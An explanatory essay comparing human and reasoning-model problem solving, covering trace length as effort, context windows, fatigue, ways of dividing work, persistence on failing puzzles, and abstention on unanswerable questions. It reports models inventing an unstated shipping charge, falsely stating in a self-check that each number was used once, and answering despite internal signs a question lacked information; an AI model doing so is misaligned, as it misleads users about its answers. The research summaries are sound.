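# How human and language-model reasoning differ, and how to divide work between them

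## What is being compared, and how work can be divided

Large language models are computer programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People now give them work that used to require a trained person, such as checking a diagnosis or searching for a proof, which raises the question of who should do which part. Test scores only partly answer that question, because much depends on how each party behaves when the work goes badly or takes a long time. A person who is making no progress gets frustrated and stops, or goes for a walk, while a model may keep producing text.

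### How a reasoning model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts a token at roughly four characters, so that 500,000 words come to about 670,000 tokens. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token that might follow. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. If q is the question and o₁, o₂, o₃ and so on are the tokens of the output, the probability of the whole output is a product:

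p(o | q) = p(o₁ | q) × p(o₂ | q, o₁) × p(o₃ | q, o₁, o₂) × …

Each factor depends on everything before it. Whatever the model has already written, right or wrong, helps to determine what it writes next.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before it gives a final answer. *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) describes how the model first samples the trace, token by token, until it produces a marker that ends the thinking. It then samples the answer, which depends on both the question and the trace. A developer can also cut the trace off after a fixed number of tokens and make the model answer from what it has so far.

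The trace can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens per problem, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, which uses GPT-5.5 as its example. The guide also describes an effort setting that the user can raise or lower.

Training partly explains what a trace contains. In the procedure that *Performative Thinking?* (2025) describes, the model receives a question, writes a trace and ends with an answer. A formal checker verifies the answer, and training then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make correct answers more likely. Because the reward depends only on the final answer, the procedure does not reward a trace for being true or for stopping at a sensible point. A model that declines to answer presumably receives no reward unless the checker accepts that as correct.

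Researchers often use the length of a model's reasoning trace to measure effort, and some evidence supports this. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* reports an experiment in which Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and their colleagues gave people and reasoning models the same seven types of problem, timing the people to the millisecond and counting the models' tokens. Problems that took people longer also took the models more tokens. Arithmetic took the least time and the fewest tokens, and a set of puzzles about transforming coloured grids took the most of both. *Performative Thinking?* gives reason for doubt. Its experiments trained small models from scratch on the recorded steps of a search algorithm, and its subtitle calls the link between length and difficulty "brittle". De Varda also points out that traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the final answer is right. Token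 count is therefore a less reliable measure of how hard a problem was for a model than of how much the model wrote.

### The context window, and what happens outside it

The model does all of this within a context window, the text it can take into account at once, including its own earlier output. Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of its technical documentation, compares the window to working memory. The window holds up to a million tokens in the company's recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2, and 200,000 in its older ones. Anthropic elsewhere equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million would be about 2,500. Accuracy and recall fall as the window fills, an effect developers call context rot.

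Failed attempts stay in the window too. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) examined ten reasoning models on mathematical and scientific problems. It found that deleting the abandoned line of reasoning from traces that had led to wrong answers raised accuracy substantially, and concluded that a model which backtracks does not fully "unsee" its earlier mistake. We would expect this from the formula above, because the mistake remains part of the text that conditions every later token.

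By default, a model has no access to anything outside its context window. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* explains that each call to a model starts from scratch. This matters most for agents, which are language models that act over many steps with tools, such as running code or searching files. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic's description of the difficulty: "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". Even within one conversation, a model may lose access to its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's guide describes a default in which the reasoning trace is removed between turns while the visible messages stay. Anthropic keeps earlier traces by default on its newer models and removes them on older ones.

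To work around this, engineers can have an agent write notes to files and read them in the next session, or have the software replace the early part of a long conversation with a summary. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that such methods usually involve irreversible choices about what to keep, and that it is hard to know in advance which details later steps will need. Larger windows do not remove the problem either. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) argues that they enlarge working memory without providing storage that lasts between sessions.

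### What is different about a person

Human working memory holds few items by comparison, but each item is a chunk that can itself contain a good deal. Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan (2026), in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, put its capacity for simple visual material at about three or four items, and *The Magical Mystery Four* gives three to five meaningful items for young adults. The letters IBM, for example, make one chunk for anyone who knows the company. People also form new chunks while they work on a task. According to Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan, working memory then needs only a pointer to each chunk, while an active part of long-term memory holds the detail. Someone who has spent a week with 500 pages may know where everything is and which parts matter, even though they could recite almost none of the text.

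People learn during a task, and that learning leaves a lasting change in them. A model's parameters normally stay fixed while it works, so whatever it picks up lasts only as long as the text does. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that operators in industrial control rooms carry in their heads the results of earlier predictions and decisions about the plant, rather than raw readings. Building up that picture takes time, and some operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do it.

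Mental work also usually feels unpleasant. *The unpleasantness of thinking* (2024) pooled 170 studies with 4,670 participants, found a strong association between mental effort and negative feeling, and concluded that effort is inherently aversive. *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?* (Grund, Roelle and Schmid, 2026) objects that the questionnaire used in all 170 studies measures how difficult a task is rather than how intensely people think, and that it is unclear whether people had chosen any of the tasks themselves. The objection seems right, but most paid work is assigned, and the original finding probably holds for assigned work. In *Mental effort and discomfort* (Hsu, Propp and colleagues, 2018), 401 people did a demanding memory task, and their discomfort rose as the task went on while the effort they reported fell.

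People tire more when a task bores them and less when it interests them. *More Effort, Less Fatigue* draws on four studies, two of which let people divide their time between mathematics and the game Tetris, and links interest in a task to more effort and less fatigue. Short breaks also help a little. In *Give me a break!*, Albulescu, Macsinga and colleagues (2022) combined 22 samples and found that such breaks raised vigour and reduced fatigue, each by about a third of a standard deviation. Both are measures of how people feel rather than how well they perform.

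This kind of discomfort is useful because it gives a person a reason to stop and ask whether to carry on. A reasoning model's sampling procedure has no obvious counterpart. Nothing in the procedure makes the thousandth token harder to produce than the tenth, although a developer can set a limit or train the model to stop sensibly.

### Three points of comparison

These differences matter most in three situations.

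One is inconclusive reasoning, which ends without enough support for any answer because the problem is too hard, the evidence is too thin or no answer exists. The sensible response is often abstention, which means declining to answer or saying that the question cannot be settled. A growing sense of wasted effort pushes a person towards abstaining, though pride or a deadline may push them to answer anyway. A model's tendency to abstain comes from its training.

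Another is sustained attention to monotonous work. People who watch for rare signals miss more of them as time passes, a decline known as the vigilance decrement. Models do not get bored in any way that would cause this decline, but a long, monotonous job may fill their context window with thousands of near-identical entries.

Work that lasts for hours involves both problems, and its effects also accumulate. A person gets tired but also gets better at the job, and keeps most of that improvement after sleeping. A model accumulates text, including its own mistakes, and when the session ends it loses any text that nobody has saved.

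### Four ways to divide a job

Suppose a council officer has six weeks to produce an eighty-page report on road safety in a town. The material consists of 600 letters from residents, ten years of accident records and two consultants' surveys. The officer can share the job with a model in four basic ways.

The officer can divide the work by whole task. The model gets all the material and writes the report, while the officer spends the six weeks on the budget. This takes the least coordination, but the report has all the model's weaknesses, and nobody else has worked closely enough on it to notice them.

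Dividing by subtask means giving the model and the officer different parts of the report. The model tabulates the accident records and drafts the descriptive chapters, while the officer talks to the police and writes the recommendations. Someone has to decide how to split the report, and a bad split leaves each without information the other has.

Routing divides work more finely, by deciding for each item whether a person or a model answers. If each of the 600 letters needs a subject label, for example, the model labels the ones it is confident about and leaves a person to label the rest, such as a letter that complains about a crossing and a councillor in the same sentence. This works only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence closely matches the share of its answers that are right.

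Finally, one party can check the other's work. The model drafts and the officer compares every figure with the records, or the officer drafts and the model looks for figures that are inconsistent between chapters. This takes more work because both parties go through the same material. The typical human failure is overreliance, which means accepting a machine's suggestion when one's own judgement would have been better.

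Real projects mix these, and the right mixture depends on the job. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, list task features that should affect the choice, including uncertainty, duration, how easily the result can be verified, and whether it can be undone. The accident table is easy to verify, unlike the recommendations, and a draft is easier to change than a report already sent to the newspapers. Checking is also work, and often monotonous. Tomašev et al. also use the idea of a span of control, from management theory, to ask how many agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptable error rate.

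Tomašev and colleagues argue that delegation also assigns responsibility and authority along with the work. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) distinguishes who does the work from how automated it is and who keeps control. It notes that a critic may find a problem but lack the authority to stop the workflow. If the model flags a wrong casualty figure on the morning of publication, someone must have the authority to hold the report back.

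### Fitts's list, and the objection to it

The idea of giving each party what it does best goes back at least to 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the future of air navigation and traffic control in the United States. It contained eleven statements about who was better at what. de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint them. In paraphrase:

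| People did better at | Machines did better at |
| --- | --- |
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Reacting quickly, and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns in what they see and hear | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning and calculation |
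| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
| Judgement | |

Some of this is out of date, especially the entry on pattern perception, but the entry on brief storage and complete erasure fits a language model's session rather well. Engineers came to call such lists MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Taken literally, they amount to a rule of automating whatever the machine does better and leaving the rest to people.

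The main objection is that automating part of a job changes the rest of it. Bainbridge argued that by taking away the easy parts of a job, automation can make the hard parts harder. Operators who no longer run a plant lose the skill of running it and no longer have an up-to-date picture of its state. When the automatic system fails, they must take over in difficult conditions with little preparation. Until then, their job is to supervise a machine that the company installed because it does the work better than they do. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process back to manual.

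Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, went further and rejected "who does what" lists. They argued that automation transforms the way people work, so the better question is how to make people and machines "get along together". *The ironies of human factors* (2025) also criticizes this style of engineering for trying to make people perform as reliably as the machines it compared them to.

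de Winter and Dodou defend the list. They treat it as a theory of which functions people end up automating, rather than as a design manual, and think it captures the most important regularity, namely that people automate what machines do better. Approaches built around teamwork, they say, do not tell a designer whether to automate a given function. That is a fair point against Dekker and Woods. The 1951 report had also seen much of the trouble coming, since it urged great caution about assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over when they broke down. Fitts himself later called the list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

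Both sides can be right about the council report. The model may well be better at tabulating ten years of accidents, and the list gives a reason to hand that part over. But the officer used to learn which junctions were dangerous by reading the records. She keeps the recommendations because they call for judgement, and she now has less to base it on. Comparing the person and the model on each part of the work is a reasonable start, provided someone then looks again at the parts the person keeps.

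### Why results need a model and a date

Fitts and his co-authors warned that they could not foresee what machines people would build. Language models change enough within months for that warning to apply. Early GPT models had context windows of about 4,000 tokens, according to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, while Anthropic's current range includes windows of a million tokens.

Models' behaviour changes just as quickly. Anthropic's engineers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, tended to wrap up tasks too early as it neared the limit of its context window, so they built a workaround that cleared the window and started afresh. Claude Opus 4.5, released two months later, no longer did this, and the workaround became useless. Any division of work planned around the fault in October would have been out of date with the new model. Findings about people last longer, and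 the control rooms Bainbridge described are still recognisable after forty years. A comparison between people and models therefore tends to go out of date because the models change, and readers can't tell whether it has unless they know which model was tested and when.

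## Who keeps thinking when a puzzle attempt is failing

People and reasoning models spend longest on the same problems, but that finding compares different problems and doesn't show what either does when a particular attempt is failing. A person or a model that can't see the pattern in a puzzle might stop after two minutes or keep trying for twenty. To decide whether to wait for a model's answer, or whether to believe it, a user needs to know which is more likely.

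### Seconds and tokens on seven tasks

De Varda, Fedorenko and their colleagues published the finding in the journal PNAS in 2025, in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*. Their tasks were sums written in digits, sums written in words, syllogisms, judgements about whether statements are consistent, intuitive judgements about everyday situations, the coloured-grid puzzles, and relational reasoning (if Anna is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carla, is Anna taller than Carla?). The number of problems and participants varied by task. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026), which reused six of the tasks, lists 32 syllogisms with 24 human participants and 84 relational problems with 310.

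The main model was DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that anyone can download. Within a task, the correlation between people's response times and the length of the model's traces averaged 0.57, where 1 would be a perfect match. Between tasks it was 0.97. The 0.97 is weaker evidence than the 0.57 because it compares task averages, and almost any measure of work would put simple sums at one end and grid puzzles at the other. The 0.57 means that trace length accounts for roughly a third of the variation in how long people take over problems of the same kind.

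Other researchers have found the match on different material. Davidson (2025), in *AI Reasoning Effort Mirrors Human Decision Time on Content Moderation Tasks*, showed 1,854 Americans and three commercial models pairs of invented social media posts and asked which was more likely to break a content policy. When the two posts were equally offensive, people took about 4.5 seconds longer, and all three models used many more tokens. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, had 120 people choose between two explanations of what happened in the middle of a short story. Trace length correlated with their response times in all seven reasoning models, at 0.23 to 0.55 after controlling for the length of the text. For DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary language model, the correlation was 0.20, which Arthur could not reliably distinguish from DeepSeek-R1's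 0.33. Some of the match may therefore come from ordinary text generation rather than from training to reason.

Models also match their effort to a task's difficulty only roughly. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes tests of ten reasoning models, most of which wrote more on harder versions of a task. But when the researchers joined two mathematics problems into one question, no model used the amount of effort predicted from the separate problems.

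### Why the comparison has to stay on one puzzle

In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Han-yu Wang (2026; a different Wang from Hu's co-author) reanalysed the data that de Varda's team released. The paper distinguishes difficulty registration from deliberation allocation, which a correlation across problems mixes together. Difficulty registration is sensitivity to how hard problems are, so that harder ones get more work. Deliberation allocation is how a solver distributes further work after running into difficulty. Two solvers can agree completely about which puzzles are hard while one drops unpromising attempts and the other continues to a wrong answer.

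We have to compare successful and failed attempts at the same puzzle to see the difference. Suppose 100 people try an easy puzzle and 100 try a hard one. On the easy puzzle, 90 people succeed after 60 seconds each and 10 fail after 50. On the hard one, 30 succeed after 200 seconds and 70 fail after 150. Failures are shorter than successes on both puzzles. But if we pool the attempts, the average failure lasts about 138 seconds and the average success 95, because most of the failures come from the hard puzzle.

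Wang deals with this by giving every puzzle its own baseline in a regression. In simplified form:

log t = puzzle baseline + solver baseline + β × c + γ × c × M

Here t is the length of an attempt, in seconds for a person and tokens for a model. c is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, and M is 1 for a model and 0 for a person. β measures how much longer people's successful attempts were than their failed ones at the same puzzle, and the interaction coefficient γ measures how far models differ from people in this respect. Taking logarithms turns differences into ratios, so seconds need not be converted into tokens.

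### Results on three tasks

Wang had enough errors to analyse three of the tasks, but not arithmetic, where the reasoning models solved every problem. The table also gives Cohen's d, the difference in average log length between wrong and right attempts, in standard deviations. A positive d means that wrong attempts were longer. Unlike the last three columns, d does not account for which puzzle each person or model was attempting.

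| Task | Human data | d, people | d, models | Slope, people | Slope, models | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid puzzles | 400 items, 4,091 trials | −0.10 | 1.47 to 3.13 | +0.24 | −0.27 | −0.66 |
| Intuitive judgements | 144 items, 1,536 trials | +0.07 | 0.59 to 1.42 | +0.10 | −0.33 | −0.41 |
| Relational reasoning | 86 items, 20,052 trials | −0.31 | 0.82 to 1.96 | +0.42 | +0.31 | −0.97 |

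The grid puzzles are the main test. People's successful attempts were about 27% longer than their failed attempts at the same puzzle, while models' failed traces were about 31% longer than their successful ones. A joint fit to both groups gives the interaction of −0.66 (95% confidence interval −0.81 to −0.50), which means the ratio of successful to failed length was about half as large for models as for people. The range for d on these puzzles covers the four models with at least 298 scored attempts.

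The models' d values overstate the effect. Qwen's QwQ-32B got 380 of 400 grid puzzles wrong, and DeepSeek-R1 got 237 of 298 wrong. The few they solved were presumably easy ones that needed only short traces. Across all puzzles, failed traces were more than twice as long as successful ones, but most of that gap disappears when comparing traces for the same puzzle.

The estimates for intuitive judgements are in the same direction. The human slope of +0.10 could be due to chance, but the difference between people and models is clear.

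Relational reasoning fits this pattern less well. When Wang analysed people and models separately, successful attempts were longer than failed ones for both. When he fitted them together on the 58 problems they shared, the human slope stayed positive but the model slope turned negative, at −0.50. The sign changed because the joint fit sets each problem's baseline mostly from the human data, which are far more plentiful. Each model had also made only five to eight errors on this task. I would not put much weight on a result whose direction depends on whether the groups are analysed separately or together. At most, it supports some difference between people and models.

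### Whose attempts these are

The paper's text is more cautious than its title, which suggests a person giving up while a model carries on. The public human data have no participant identifiers, so Wang's human slope compares people who failed a puzzle with other people who solved it, instead of following individuals. People who are generally more careful may be both slower and more accurate. Wang also kept only first attempts, so a quick wrong answer may be a guess by someone who expected another try.

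Each model has one run per puzzle, so the model slope compares, for example, a failed trace from one model with a successful trace from another, after adjusting for how much each model usually writes. To learn whether DeepSeek-R1 writes more when it fails a puzzle it sometimes solves, we would need to run it on the same puzzle several times.

Some of the samples are also small. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had only 43 grid puzzles in the data and got four wrong. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b produced a grid that the scoring program could read in only 119 of 400 cases. All six reasoning models are open-weight models from 2025, so none is close to the best models of late 2026.

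There is some evidence that closed models take longer over answers they get wrong. In *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models*, which used multiple-choice questions on oral surgery, OpenAI's o3 took a median of 2.5 seconds over wrong answers and 2.0 over right ones. These were answers to different questions, so the ones it got wrong may have taken longer because they were harder. *How AI agents search* found that agents' correct answers usually came with shorter and less repetitive searches, but the effects were generally small and some agents did not show them.

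### What the long attempts contain

People solve the grid puzzles by editing a grid, and the software logs each edit. These logs are a better record of work than time, because someone can spend a long time just staring at the screen. Among wrong attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits and the slowest quarter had a median of 79. Some people evidently stopped early, while others did a lot of work and still got the puzzle wrong. Wang calls this selective persistence.

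When Wang added the number of edits to the regression, the human slope fell from 0.24 to 0.125, so about half of the extra time on successful attempts is associated with extra editing. Part of that time may have little to do with thinking, since only people who solve a puzzle have to finish drawing the answer. The slope was also steeper on the hardest puzzles (0.32) than on the easiest quarter (0.13). This is consistent with people selectively abandoning hard puzzles, but hard puzzles may also take longer to draw.

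Wang compared the text of the models' failed and successful traces, adjusting for length. On the grid puzzles, failed traces contained 0.43 more hedges (words such as "wait", "actually" and "hmm") per 1,000 characters, or roughly 17 more in a trace of 10,000 tokens (about 40,000 characters). The rate of explicit self-corrections, such as "scratch that", did not differ reliably. On relational reasoning, failed traces instead had a rate of repeated five-word sequences that was 7.4 percentage points higher, and they used a narrower vocabulary.

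Hedging did not reliably differ on the relational task, and repetition was no higher in failed traces on the grid puzzles. Detecting a failing attempt from its wording would therefore require knowing how failed attempts tend to be worded on that kind of problem.

DeepSeek-V3, which has no separate reasoning trace, also produced longer outputs on the relational problems it got wrong. Training to reason may strengthen this tendency, but it does not seem to be the only cause.

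### When it pays to stop

A long failed attempt is not necessarily a mistake. Resource-rational analysis, an approach in psychology that treats thinking as something with a price, gives a rule for when to stop. In the one-step version that Wang uses, the net value of one more unit of thinking is:

E[V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) | sₜ] − κ

A solver should keep thinking about a puzzle while the expected gain from one more unit of thinking exceeds κ, the penalty for that unit. This condition is E[V(sₜ₊₁) | sₜ] − V(sₜ) > κ, where sₜ is everything the solver has worked out after t units, V(sₜ) is the expected value of stopping there and giving the best available answer, and E is the expectation given the current state.

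Suppose a right answer is worth £10. A minute of a person's time costs 40p, and the text a model writes in a comparable time costs 2p. After one minute, the solver either has a promising idea or has none. The next minute adds 20 percentage points to the chance of success if the solver has an idea, and two points otherwise.

| After one minute | Expected gain from the next | Person, at 40p | Model, at 2p |
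| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A promising idea | £2.00 | +£1.60, so continue | +£1.98, so continue |
| No idea | 20p | −20p, so stop | +18p, so continue |

A person with no idea how to solve the puzzle stops after a minute, with a wrong answer or none. The successes come from people who had an idea and kept going, so successful attempts are longer. The model keeps going in both cases. If the gain from continuing without an idea halves every minute, from 20p to 10p, 5p, 2.5p and then 1.25p, and each minute costs 2p, the model should go on for four more minutes and then stop. Those four minutes cost 8p and add 3.75 percentage points to the chance of success, worth 37.5p, so they are worthwhile even though more than 96 in 100 of these extended attempts still fail. Because the model solves the promising cases sooner, many of its longest traces are failures.

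In this example, people and models have the same abilities and expectations, and a difference in the effort of taking another step is enough to produce something like Wang's pattern. The real explanation could be different. Models might overestimate what another step will achieve, or training might have rewarded some feature of long traces whether or not it helped, a possibility that Wang takes from Hu. A model trained that way could keep writing long after the extra text had stopped helping.

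A model's tendency to continue or stop comes from training, not from working out this sum as it goes, but the rule helps us judge whether that tendency is worth its cost. If training rewards only the final answer, an extra token doesn't lower the reward unless the developer adds a penalty for length. The user pays for the extra tokens later. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a processor for language models, notes that OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output. The 2p also leaves out the user's waiting time. If an engineer sits idle until the model finishes, the model's next minute costs closer to 42p, and it should have stopped when the person did.

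Wang proposes an experiment to test whether the extra text is useful. Researchers would run the same model on the same problem many times, with a random token limit for each run, and measure accuracy at each limit. If accuracy kept rising with the limit, the long failures would be a side effect of allowing the model to write more, which also produces extra successes. If accuracy levelled off while the traces kept growing, the extra text would be waste.

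### Whether trace length measures thinking

Critics of de Varda's paper have so far come closest to running that experiment. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) varied the length of the traces that gpt-oss-120b wrote on six of the original tasks, and in one condition removed the trace. Accuracy barely changed on five of the six. On a set of 12 sums, the model used about as many tokens for single-digit numbers as for double-digit ones, while people took longer over the double digits. Vankov and colleagues suggest that models have learned to write more on harder problems because those problems came with longer worked examples in their training data.

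De Varda and colleagues replied that traces are linked to accuracy and that their length captures important aspects of a problem's complexity. Their reply has partial support from Hu and Wang, who compared easier and harder sums in four ways, such as sums of two numbers with sums of three, using two models at three effort settings. The models used more tokens on the harder sums in 47 of 48 comparisons, although some of the differences were too small to be reliable.

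Hu and Wang also cite earlier work by Hu and others that seems to me to count against the training-data explanation. Models trained to imitate the traces of a stronger reasoning model reproduced the long format, but their average correlation with human response times was only 0.34, against 0.64 for the models they imitated. If long worked examples were enough to produce the correlation, the imitating models should have reproduced most of it.

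The evidence on whether more thinking helps is weak either way. Hu and Wang found that the effort setting hardly changed how much the models wrote on arithmetic and changed it only modestly on other tasks. They conclude that the setting caps how much a model writes, and that training has already fixed the amount for each problem. The correlation with human times was also almost the same at every setting, but we would expect that if the setting did little. A weak setting could also explain some of Vankov's result, but not why removing the trace did so little harm. The small effect of removing it suggests that the model did not need the trace on many of these problems.

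The other two objections concern what the correlation means. Hu and Wang report Dujmović's objection that two systems, like a bird and a car, can behave alike without working alike. De Varda and colleagues largely accept this. They claim a similarity in how much effort problems take, which they think needs explaining, but do not claim that the brain and the model use the same procedure. Hu argued in a letter that a trace may be "performative scaffolding", text that influences what the model writes next without describing the computation behind it. The reply was that a trace need not be accurate to predict how long people take, just as people's spoken accounts of their own reasoning need not be accurate.

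I think de Varda and colleagues are right on that last point, because we can count a trace's tokens without believing its content. But the objections do rule out the common reading of a long trace as a sign that the model was thorough, since it may have written 5,000 tokens that made no difference to the answer.

### What to make of a long trace

A collaborator usually sees one answer to one problem, without knowing how hard the problem was. The raw values of d are more useful here than the slopes, because the collaborator doesn't need to know whether a long trace is a bad sign because the puzzle was hard or because the attempt went wrong. On the grid puzzles, the length of a model's trace was a fairly good indicator of whether its answer was right, but the time a person took was almost no help in judging theirs. On all three tasks, an unusually long trace was a reason to check the answer.

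Whether a trace is unusually long depends on the model and the kind of task. In Davidson's experiment, o3 used an average of about 300 reasoning tokens per pair of posts, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro about 900 and xAI's Grok 4 about 1,600, so a 1,000-token trace would be exceptional for o3 but ordinary for Gemini. A team could collect a few hundred ordinary traces from the model it uses, find the length that only one in ten exceeds, and check whether errors are more common above it.

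Davidson suggests using long traces to pick out cases for human review. This is sensible, but the reviewer may find the same cases hard. In Arthur's experiment, people chose the right explanation from two options 82.5% of the time on items that DeepSeek-R1 got right, but only 47.8% of the time on items it got wrong, which is no better than chance. Passing the model's failures to any available person would have achieved very little there. The reviewer needs something the model lacked, such as specialist knowledge or a way to find out what actually happened.

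Starting again can also be better than letting a long attempt run, because a fresh run does not carry the abandoned reasoning in its context window. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) tested an extreme version of this on formal proofs, which a computer can check. The researchers had a model skip its reasoning trace, write several short attempts and keep any proof that passed. This solved 36.4% of one set of problems, compared with 34.8% for a single attempt with full reasoning, and used about a quarter of the tokens. Without an automatic checker, somebody has to work out which attempt is right.

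*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* reports that DeepSeek-R1 has a "sweet spot" of reasoning length, beyond which more thinking can make its answers worse. A user who sees only the final answer would not know that the model had passed that point, because a model often gives an answer even when its reasoning has not reached a conclusion.

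## Questions that have no answer

Every coloured-grid puzzle has a solution, so someone who keeps working on one may still find it. But real requests often leave out something the answer depends on, and then more thinking can't help. The right response is to abstain, preferably while saying what is missing.

### A shipping charge that nobody stated

A shop sells an appliance for $99.99. A television advertisement offers the same appliance for three payments of $29.98 plus a shipping charge. How much does a buyer save by ordering from the advertisement?

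The three payments come to $89.94, which is $10.05 less than the shop price. The saving is $10.05 minus the shipping charge, which the problem doesn't give. A careful solver would stop there, perhaps adding that the advertised offer is the better deal if shipping costs less than $10.05.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* that a reasoning model given a problem like this assumed a shipping charge of $9.99, which appeared nowhere in the question, and answered 6. With the prices above, that would be a saving of six cents. Someone who saw only the answer would think the two offers cost almost the same, but if shipping were free, the advertised offer would be about $10 cheaper.

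Sometimes a model gets stuck instead. Another of their problems is to evaluate an expression containing the undefined symbol ⊗. In one trace, the model kept returning to the same phrase in the question and trying a new reading of it. It considered that the problem might lack information, but then carried on.

A person would probably add up the payments, look for the shipping charge and stop. The closest evidence comes from *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026). Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues recruited 126 people online and analysed the 83 who passed an attention check. Each person saw six of 24 questions, which were a mix of school arithmetic and common sense. For each question, they chose "Answerable" or "Not definitively answerable", then typed the answer or what was missing.

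People recognised unanswerable questions more often than chance, and spent about as long on them as on answerable ones. But answerable hard arithmetic problems took them roughly 39% longer than unanswerable ones. This fits the idea that people work through a problem until they reach a gap and then stop.

The reasoning models, from six families, abstained less reliably than the people. Four small models examined more closely wrote an average of 1,261 tokens on unanswerable questions and 1,055 on answerable ones. A mention of the missing information typically appeared within the first quarter of a trace, which then continued.

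Both groups knew that some questions might lack information, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But the human results come from people who expected gaps, and most of us don't expect them when we read an email.

### How often models abstained in 2025

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is a much broader test that combines 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 unanswerable ones. The unanswerable questions lack context, have an unclear purpose, rest on a false premise, ask for an opinion, need recent information or have no known answer. One asks how much of a drug to give a dog, at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. The researchers made unanswerable mathematics and science problems by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary test items.

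The researchers tested 20 models, mainly measuring how often each one abstained on unanswerable questions. A small language model graded the responses, counting caveats and requests for clarification as abstention. Its judgements were 88% accurate on a human-labelled sample. Abstention rates ranged from nearly 100% on one set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones.

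To isolate the effect of reasoning, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average. They abstained less even on mathematics, where they were better at solving answerable problems. The researchers also varied one model's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens. Accuracy rose with the limit, but abstention stayed flat or got worse. The reasoning traces contained plenty of doubt, but the final answers often left it out.

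Two pairs of models are a narrow basis for a claim about reasoning in general, and OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results when the researchers changed its effort setting. But a later comparison of six pairs by Tsvilodub and colleagues supports the claim. The ordinary models in those pairs were better at abstaining than at answering, and reasoning training reversed this.

### Whether models know that a question is unanswerable

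Liu and colleagues investigated whether models fail to detect missing information or detect it and answer anyway. They gave five open-weight models mathematics problems that another team had made unanswerable, for instance by deleting a key quantity. They told the models not to add assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. The models still abstained on only 17% to 54% of these problems.

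The researchers then interrupted the failed attempts at various points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the attempts that had run out of tokens, the model could correctly answer "I don't know" at one of these points. Many models could also explain what was wrong with the problem.

That explanation is weaker evidence than it seems, because asking why a question is unanswerable reveals that it has no answer. A second test avoids this problem. The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell answerable from unanswerable problems using only the numbers inside the model as it reasoned. By the end of the trace, the probe was right more than 80% of the time for most of the models.

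Liu and colleagues conclude that the models "err knowingly". Their results support a weaker claim, because a probe can detect information that has little effect on what the model writes. The models also had less confidence in "I don't know" in the failed attempts than in the successful ones, and produced that answer at fewer of the stopping points. They seem to have had some information about the gap, but it was too weak to change the answer.

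### Puzzles beyond a model's ability

Some questions have an answer that a particular model can't find. Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, studied these with Countdown puzzles, in which the solver combines a set of numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. One puzzle asks for 151 from 99, 68, 52, 37, 65, 8, 90 and 44. A solution exists:

(65 + 90) + (44 − 8 × (52 + 37)) ÷ (99 + 68) = 151

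A model without special training repeatedly labelled an expression as final and correct, then calculated that it didn't equal 151. The researchers call such attempts futile reasoning. In most of them, the model produced a plausible solution that contained an error. In one case, it used the number 6 twice, then wrote in its check that it had used each number once. In another 30% to 40% of futile attempts, the model kept trying combinations without stopping.

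By default, the five models almost never refused, whether a puzzle had three numbers or eight. Telling them that they could admit ignorance prevented fewer than 20% of the futile attempts on the hardest puzzles. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b still never refused, while DeepSeek-V3.2 and the largest Qwen model refused more readily.

The researchers ran each puzzle several times on Qwen3-32B and counted a puzzle as solvable if the model succeeded in more than half of the runs. With permission to refuse, the model wrongly attempted an unsolvable puzzle in 20% of cases and wrongly refused a solvable one in 3.4%. On the hardest puzzles, it refused only about 30% of those it couldn't solve, and it also refused about 10% of those it could. Permission therefore made the model more willing to refuse, but it was still not good at choosing which puzzles to refuse.

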